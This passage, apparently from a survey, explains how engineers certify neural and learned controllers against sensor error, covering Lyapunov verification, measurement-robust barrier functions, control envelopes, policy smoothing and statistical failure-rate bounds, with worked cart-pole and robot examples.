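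Li and colleagues give a theorem of this kind for any bounded disturbance. In their equations, the controller receives the exact state and the disturbance acts on the physics. But the proof treats the controller and the physics as one function of the state and the disturbance, so an engineer can put the disturbance into the controller's input instead. The theorem then covers persistent sensor noise, which their basic Lyapunov theorem, without b, does not cover.

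### Checking the decrease on a box

α,β-CROWN checks properties on boxes, while the states with V < c usually form a curved set. One could check the decrease on a box around that set, but it may fail in corners that the machine never visits. Li and colleagues instead ask the verifier to prove that at least one of two statements holds at every state in the box:

- V decreases as required, and the next state is still in the box.
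- V is at least c.

The states in the box with V < c then form an invariant set, because each of them leads to another such state. Sensor error is one more input with its own range. For the pole, the verifier would search over leans from −12 to 12 degrees and errors from −0.5 to 0.5, and use branch and bound where the first bounds are too loose.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduced this form of the check. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box, but certified only the largest set V < c that fits inside it. For example, take a loop that shrinks two coordinates by 10% per step, with a square box and V equal to the squared distance from the origin. The new check certifies the whole square, which has 27% more area than the circle certified by the older methods. The difference matters more for complicated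 machines. For a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, a gradient search always found violations of the older condition somewhere in the box, so that condition could not be proved.

The check is hardest close to the target. With exact sensors, V and its next value are both zero at the target, which leaves no margin for loose bounds. For this reason, Yang and colleagues made the verifier split boxes at the target, and Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance. With noise, an engineer can create a margin by choosing a slightly larger b. Raising b from 0.15 to 0.16 for the pole increases the proved final distance from 1.5 to 1.6 degrees.

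### Estimation error that dies out

Some of Yang and colleagues' controllers don't receive the full state. One has to balance a pendulum from its angle alone, with a motor that can supply only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Another keeps the planar quadrotor at a constant height using six lidar beams. In both cases, a second network estimates the state. It predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected readings.

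The proof shows that the state x and the estimation error e together go to zero. It assumes exact sensor readings, and the only uncertainty is in the initial values of x and e. Once the estimate is correct, it stays correct. The theorem therefore covers estimation error that dies out, but not persistent sensor noise.

In the simple filter from earlier, an initial error of 0.5 degrees falls below 0.003 degrees in 50 steps if the sensor is exact. If the sensor has a constant bias, the error it causes never fades. To cover a biased sensor, the engineer would have to add the sensor error to the query, include the term b, and accept a final distance above zero.

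Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor, whose loop has eight variables. The researchers call this size moderate and the number of dimensions the main obstacle. They reduced the computation needed for training by searching for violations with gradients and running the verifier only at the end. They also found that an earlier published method had skipped parts of the box when verifying a six-variable aircraft model, and that the corrected version failed.

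All these proofs assume a known model of the physics. Yang and colleagues account for nonlinear effects and motor limits, but not for model error.

### Barrier functions with measurement error

A barrier function can make a machine safe without any proof about the network. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. While the machine runs, a safety filter replaces the network's action with the closest one that satisfies

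rate of change of h ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. The nearer the machine is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach that edge, so it never crosses it.

Suppose a robot is p metres from a wall and drives towards it at speed v. With h = p and α = 1 per second, the condition is v ≤ p. If the distance reading is 0.4 metres too high, the sensor still reads 0.4 metres when the robot reaches the wall, and the filter lets it keep driving at up to 0.4 metres per second.

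Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for this error. They consider machines in which the action u affects the motion linearly, so that the rate of change of h is A + B·u, where A and B depend on the state. The filter computes everything at the estimated state x̂ and requires

A(x̂) + B(x̂)·u − (m + n·‖u‖) ≥ −α·h(x̂).

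Here m and n are the error bound multiplied by Lipschitz constants. They are upper limits on how much the other terms could differ between the estimated and true states. For the robot, the effect of v on the distance is the same everywhere, so n is zero and m is 0.4. The condition becomes v ≤ reading − 0.4, and reading − 0.4 is never more than the true distance.

In other machines the error can make it unclear which action helps. One unit of action can raise the rate of change of h by at most ‖B‖, but it also raises the required margin by n. If n is at least as large as ‖B‖, acting never improves the guaranteed rate, and the best choice is to do nothing. The condition then holds only if the machine is safe without any action, by a margin of at least m. If this fails for even one possible reading, h can't serve as a robust barrier function. For example, when a car is heading straight for a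 post, steering left helps if the post is slightly to the right and hurts if it is slightly to the left. With a large enough position error, the filter can't determine which side the post is on.

The condition can also fail when a safe action exists. At a reading of 0.3 metres, it requires the robot to reverse at 0.1 metres per second or more. A robot without a reverse gear can't do this, even though standing still would be safe.

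In practice, engineers often let the filter violate the condition for a large penalty, so that it always returns some action. Dean and colleagues describe this version, but the guarantee doesn't hold whenever the filter violates the condition. The theorem assumes an exact model of the physics and continuous control. It also assumes that the estimation error is a bounded, fixed function of the state, as with a miscalibrated sensor, so it doesn't cover noise that varies randomly over time. Finally, it requires the filter's output to be locally Lipschitz, which the paper leaves for future work to prove.

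### When the safe set contains hopeless states

Even with exact readings, limits on the action can make the pole impossible to recover. If the controller can shift the pole by at most 1 degree per step, a lean of 6 degrees grows to 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2 degrees despite a full push. The pole is still well short of the 12-degree limit, but no controller can stop it from getting there. Only leans of up to 5 degrees are recoverable, so a barrier function built from the 12-degree limit would eventually require a larger push than the controller can make.

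*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) handles this with a backup controller. The engineer first finds a small set of states, such as leans close to upright, in which this controller is known to keep the machine. The filter then works with the larger set of all states from which the backup controller would bring the machine into the small set within a fixed time, staying safe on the way. Every state in the larger set has a safe action, because the machine can always switch to the backup controller.

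They tested the method on a simulated Segway that was commanded to drive at 1 metre per second towards a line it must not cross. Its position estimate was 0.4 metres too low. With the backup method alone, the Segway left the safe set after 3 seconds, but adding margins for measurement error kept it inside. They also ran the method on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

The backup controller guarantees a safe action only when the readings are exact. With measurement error, the margins may rule that action out. Cosner and colleagues' definition requires that some action satisfy the stricter conditions, so an engineer still has to show that one exists for each machine.

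### Control envelopes and perturbations

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the allowed actions at each state. An existing proof, in a logic for programs that include differential equations, shows that any controller obeying the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The remaining step is to prove that the network obeys the envelope when its input and output contain errors.

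Suppose a robot is at distance p from a wall and chooses a new speed at least every T seconds. If it can only drive forwards, the envelope allows any speed v from 0 up to p/T. This is safe when the robot carries out its chosen speed exactly. At the wall, the only allowed speed is 0, and the smallest error in carrying it out causes a crash. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can keep adding up until the robot touches the wall. No positive bound on the error is small enough to prevent a crash, so no network can pass the check under this envelope, and the robot has to be able to reverse.

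Teuber and colleagues express the requirement as a game. The good demon chooses the control actions, and the bad angel chooses the errors and the behaviour of the surroundings. An envelope is robust if the demon can always win. They found that a published envelope for adaptive cruise control is not robust, because it relies on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. They revised it and proved the new version safe.

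The verifier checks a single decision by the network. For every combination of true state in the invariant set, allowed sensor error and allowed output error, the action that reaches the machine must be one that the envelope allows at the true state. The proof about the envelope then extends this to unlimited time, including the moments between decisions.

In the robot example, the controller is the formula v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), with T = 1 and errors of up to 0.25 in both the distance reading and the speed. At the wall, a reading of 0.25 gives a speed of −0.256, and the worst output error raises it to −0.006, so the robot still backs away, but only just. If the formula used 10 instead of 9.5, the robot would stand still at the wall without errors and could crash with any error at all.

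### Choosing number formats within the bound

The allowed output error can also cover rounding. Teuber and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point and run quickly on simple hardware. The program Daisy chooses how many digits each quantity needs to keep the total rounding error within the bound. With 32 bits throughout, the robot's formula had a rounding error of about 0.000005 and took 68 machine cycles. The proof allows an error of 0.25, so Daisy could reduce the formats to at most 17 bits, which cut the time to 30 cycles. Accounting for rounding in this way closes the gap between proof and deployed network that Szász and colleagues exploited, as long as the total error, including any from the motor, stays within 0.25.

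The savings were much smaller for real networks. The cruise-control network has 256 units and over 12,000 weights. Its proof took 9.3 minutes when allowing an error of 1.0 in the acceleration, compared with 2 minutes when no error is allowed. Mixed formats saved 3.7% of the bits but didn't save time. For two networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, the proofs took 27 and 19 minutes, and mixed formats saved 5% to 6% of the bits.

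Only the robot example includes sensor error; the cruise-control and aircraft proofs allow errors only in the controller's output. An engineer can still use those proofs with a noisy sensor by also certifying a bound on how much the noise changes the controller's action. In the cruise-control example, if noise never changes the acceleration by more than 0.6, it counts as an output error of up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of the allowed error for rounding. The bound must hold at every state in the invariant set.

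## Statistical guarantees for whole episodes

An engineer can't compute invariant sets for a controller delivered as a sealed program, or for a machine whose physics nobody can model accurately. But the engineer can still run the machine many times and count the failures. These counts support guarantees about probabilities and averages, for example that the pole stays up in at least 95% of episodes. Which sensor errors the guarantee covers depends on how the test runs generated them.

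### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing uses runs with random errors to prove a guarantee against the most damaging errors. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) extended it from image classifiers to control in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their method adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every channel, to each observation before the controller receives it. The noise is part of the controller in use as well as in testing.

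Suppose a controller makes a single decision and succeeds if the noisy reading is below some threshold. If it succeeds 97.7% of the time, the threshold is two standard deviations above the true reading. A sensor error of size σ can use up one of these, and the success rate falls to 84.1%. In general, an error of size B can lower a success probability p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. Without the added noise, an error just large enough to cross the threshold would turn certain success into certain failure.

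Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula is a lower limit for any controller and any physics over a whole episode. B then limits the combined size of all the errors ε₁, ε₂ and so on:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

The proof is difficult because later errors can depend on earlier noise. The controller's action partly reveals the noise it received, and an adversary can use this to choose the next error. The noisy readings over several steps therefore don't follow the shifted bell curve that the proof for image classifiers requires. Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary gains nothing by randomising. Then they work backwards from the last step, moving the error budget into earlier steps without changing the worst-case probability. This puts the whole budget in one channel of the first reading, which is the same case as the threshold example.

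That example also shows that nobody can improve the formula without knowing something about the system. But the guarantee doesn't require any single decision to be robust. Zhang and colleagues computed certificates for individual decisions, so one uncertified decision is enough to lose their guarantee on an episode's reward.

### What the budget covers

The noise bounds in earlier sections apply to each reading separately, however many readings are wrong. Here, the limit applies to the combined error over the whole episode, so a long run of small errors can reach it. An error of 0.5 degrees at each of 200 steps has a combined size of 0.5 × √200 = 7.1 degrees.

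Take the pole controller u = −0.3(x + δ) and add noise with σ = 2 degrees. The lean then has a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees, so the pole practically never passes 12 degrees. If it never falls in 10,000 test episodes, its chance of staying up is at least 99.97%, with 95% confidence. The formula turns this into the following guarantees:

| Sensor error | Combined size | Guaranteed chance of staying up |
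|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1°, 200 steps | 1.4° | 99.7% |
| One reading off by 5° | 5° | 82% |
| Constant 0.5°, 200 steps | 7.1° | 46% |
| Constant 0.5°, 500 steps | 11.2° | 1.5% |

In all four cases the pole would almost certainly stay up, because these errors move it by at most 1.5 degrees. The guarantees are so low because the formula ignores the loop's ability to recover and also has to hold for systems in which one misreading determines the outcome.

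Adding more noise reduces the effect of a given budget, but it also makes the controller worse. With σ = 7.1 degrees, the lean would have a standard deviation of 4.9 degrees. The lean would be beyond 12 degrees at two or three of every 200 steps on average, and one such step ends the episode. Choosing the best fixed gain instead of 0.3 reduces the standard deviation only to 4.7 degrees.

Kumar and colleagues trained their controllers with the added noise and tested each on 10,000 episodes. On the cart-pole and on a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an unprotected controller earned under a real attack. For full games of Pong, the guarantee did not scale with the length of the game. Their attack on the smoothed controllers did much less damage than the guarantee allowed, and they could not tell whether the guarantee was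 loose or the attack was weak.

Software generates the added noise, so in deployment it has the distribution that the proof assumes. The guarantee also covers every sequence of errors within the budget, including a constant bias or errors timed to excite a resonance. Everything else, such as the starting states, the physics and the sensor's ordinary noise, has to match the test episodes.

### Guarantees on reward

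The same formula gives a guarantee on average reward. Suppose half of all episodes score 500 and the other half 200, for an average of 350. Errors with a combined size of σ can reduce the share that scores 500 from 50% to 15.9%. Ignoring sampling error, the guaranteed average is 200 + 0.159 × 300 = 248. With 10,000 episodes, each estimated probability could be off by 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, which lowers the guarantee slightly.

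Later work tightened and extended these bounds. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CROP, a 2022 framework with two ways to bound reward. One samples noisy runs, as Kumar and colleagues do. The other searches through the actions that errors could change and gives tighter bounds.

Their own contribution concerns rare bad outcomes, which an average can hide. They replace the average of the total reward X with

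(1/β)·log E[exp(βX)],

where E stands for the average and β is negative. This is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times its variance. For example, a controller that always scores 10 has a value of 10. One that scores 20 or 2 with equal probability averages 11, but for β = −0.4 its value is only 3.7.

Li, Panda and Xiang computed lower bounds on this value, with 99% confidence, for a simulated spacecraft landing, the cart-pole and a machine maintenance problem. Training with a negative β generally raised the bounds, even those on the plain average. In the landing task, the bounds improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8. The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A risk-averse controller repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a misreading is less likely to change its decision. A controller that is too risk-averse repairs too early and wastes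 money.

Many of the tested budgets were too large for a strong guarantee. If the absolute errors sum to at most a budget B, they can change the probability of any outcome by up to 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. In the landing task, σ was 0.05, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of up to 68 percentage points and a budget of 0.3 allows up to 99.7. The tested budgets went up to 1. In the maintenance problem, σ was 0.5, so a budget of 1 allows a change of up to 68 points.

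The derivation also assumes that only the first observation contains a deliberate error. Li, Panda and Xiang argue that this error affects everything that follows. But an engineer would need an argument like the one by Kumar and colleagues to cover a sensor that is wrong at every step.

### Counting failures in 10,000 episodes

Smoothing changes the controller, but an engineer can also leave it as it is and estimate how often it fails under a stated kind of noise. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for customers who can only send observations to a supplier's controller and receive actions back. It counts an episode as a failure if the controller misses its goal or exceeds a limit on safety violations. The goal criterion is needed because a controller that ends every episode immediately never violates a safety limit.

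One task is to steer a simulated robot to a goal. Without noise, a controller trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, reached the goal in every episode but exceeded the safety limit in 1,060 of 10,000. The observed failure rate is 10.6%, but the true rate could be higher.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a small probability of seeing 1,060 or fewer failures. GS and colleagues wanted nine such bounds to hold together with 90% confidence, one for each combination of three levels of observation noise and three of action noise. The union bound guarantees this if each has at most a 10%/9, or about 1.1%, probability of being wrong. The resulting bound is 11.3%, which exceeds the 5% limit, so the controller fails. Correcting for nine settings raises the bound by only about 0.3 percentage points, from about 11.0%.

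The second controller in this table comes from TRPO-Lagrangian, a training method that penalises safety violations. The noise is bell-curve noise on the observations only:

| Controller | Noise level | Observed failures | Upper bound | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 10.6% | 11.3% | fails |
| PPO | 0.05 | 29.0% | 30.0% | fails |
| PPO | 0.10 | 45.8% | 47.0% | fails |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 2.9% | 3.3% | passes |
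| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 38.9% | 40.0% | fails |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.10 | 67.4% | 68.5% | fails |

The controller that passes without noise does worse than the other once the sensors are noisy, so an engineer who tested only with exact readings would have picked the wrong one.

Passing a test with one kind of noise also doesn't guarantee passing with another. The TRPO-Lagrangian controller passed every test against a bounded attack. When the attack could cause observation errors of up to 0.06, the controller failed in 2.9% of episodes, the same rate as without errors. With uniform random noise at level 0.05, it failed in 25.2%. These results are comparable only if both noise levels use the same scale. If they do, the attack was much weaker than random noise, and the worst errors up to 0.06 must be far more damaging than the test suggests. Either way, the certificate covers only the errors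 produced by the attack as programmed.

The bounds on average reward were mostly too loose to use. In one setting, the PPO controller averaged a reward of 26.5, but its guaranteed average was only −273.5. Hoeffding's inequality, which produces these bounds, uses only the range of possible rewards, and the gap of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of 20,000.

Testing against a 5% limit on the failure rate can take far fewer than 10,000 episodes. For a single setting at 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough, or 77 with one failure. But the tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible, which can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 5%, and the tester stops after 45 episodes if there are no failures but otherwise continues to 77. The controller then passes 14.5%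 of the time instead of at most 10%.

### Errors that last a whole episode

The random noise in CORE-RL affects each observation independently, so a long run of errors in the same direction practically never occurs. With independent errors of up to 0.6 degrees, the earlier pole controller with a gain of 0.21 would almost certainly get through 10,000 episodes without a fall, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.023% with 90% confidence. But a sensor with a constant error of 0.6 degrees makes the pole pass 12 degrees at step 303 of every episode. The certificate is correct for independent noise but does not cover that sensor, just as random noise did not reveal the resonance attack on the cart-pole.

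Policy smoothing handles this case correctly. Over 500 steps, a constant error of 0.6 degrees has a combined size of 13.4 degrees. With σ = 2 degrees, the guaranteed chance of staying up is below 0.1%, so the engineer would know the guarantee doesn't cover this error.

To include lasting errors in a sampling test, an engineer can replay whole recordings of real sensor error instead of drawing new noise at each step. Each recording counts as one sample, as in conformal calibration. If the recordings come from 50 sensors, 10,000 simulated episodes still contain only 50 independent biases. Even if none of the 50 sensors causes a fall, the upper bound on the share of all sensors that would cause one is 4.5% at 90% confidence.

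### How wrong the sensor model may be

CORE-RL starts from a noise level and estimates the failure rate, whereas *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* starts from a tolerated loss of reward and solves for the change in the sensor. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the controller's readings reveal the state only imperfectly. A table gives the probability of each reading in each state, and a change of size δ lets every probability rise or fall by up to δ. Unlike the sampling methods, this calculation requires a full model of the system.

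The program finds the largest tolerable δ by binary search, as in the search for a certified radius. At each step, it must find the most damaging table.

That table can stay fixed over time, as when a calibration has shifted, or it can vary with the controller's past readings. A rover example shows the difference. The rover can take a short route through sand or a longer, safe one. It can cross sand that is small-grained and angular, or large-grained and smooth, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. It measures grain size first and then texture.

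Suppose the sand is large-grained and angular, so the rover should stay out. It will enter by mistake if it reads the size correctly but misreads the texture as smooth, or if it misreads the size as small but reads the texture correctly. A fixed table has one probability of misreading the texture, so raising it makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely. If the table can vary with past readings, then in the worst case the probability of misreading the texture is high after a correct size reading (11% with δ = 0.1) and low after a wrong one (1%).

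For a tolerated loss of 10%, the largest δ was 0.1078 with a fixed table and 0.1006 with a varying one. A δ that is safe for a varying table is always safe for a fixed one too, and it is usually easier to compute. For a larger problem with 6,273 states, the calculation took about 6 minutes with a varying table and 3.5 hours with a fixed one, though the two runs used somewhat different settings.

The tolerance depends heavily on the task. In one standard test problem, where the controller has to work out from unreliable sounds which door hides a tiger, a tolerated loss of 5% allows the probabilities to change by only 0.3 percentage points. In another, where a rover chooses rocks to sample, the same loss allows a change of 14 points, and even the worst change possible in the model reduces the reward by only 35%.

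The analysis assumes that a reading with zero probability in the original table stays impossible, so it does not cover new kinds of fault, such as a sensor that starts to report values it never reported in the laboratory. Under the analysis, long runs of errors are also very rare unless δ is large. If each reading has at most an 11% chance of being wrong whatever came before, the probability of ten wrong readings in a row is at most about one in four billion. A sensor that gets stuck in one episode out of a thousand produces such runs far more often, because once it is stuck, the chance that the next reading is wrong can be close to 100%.
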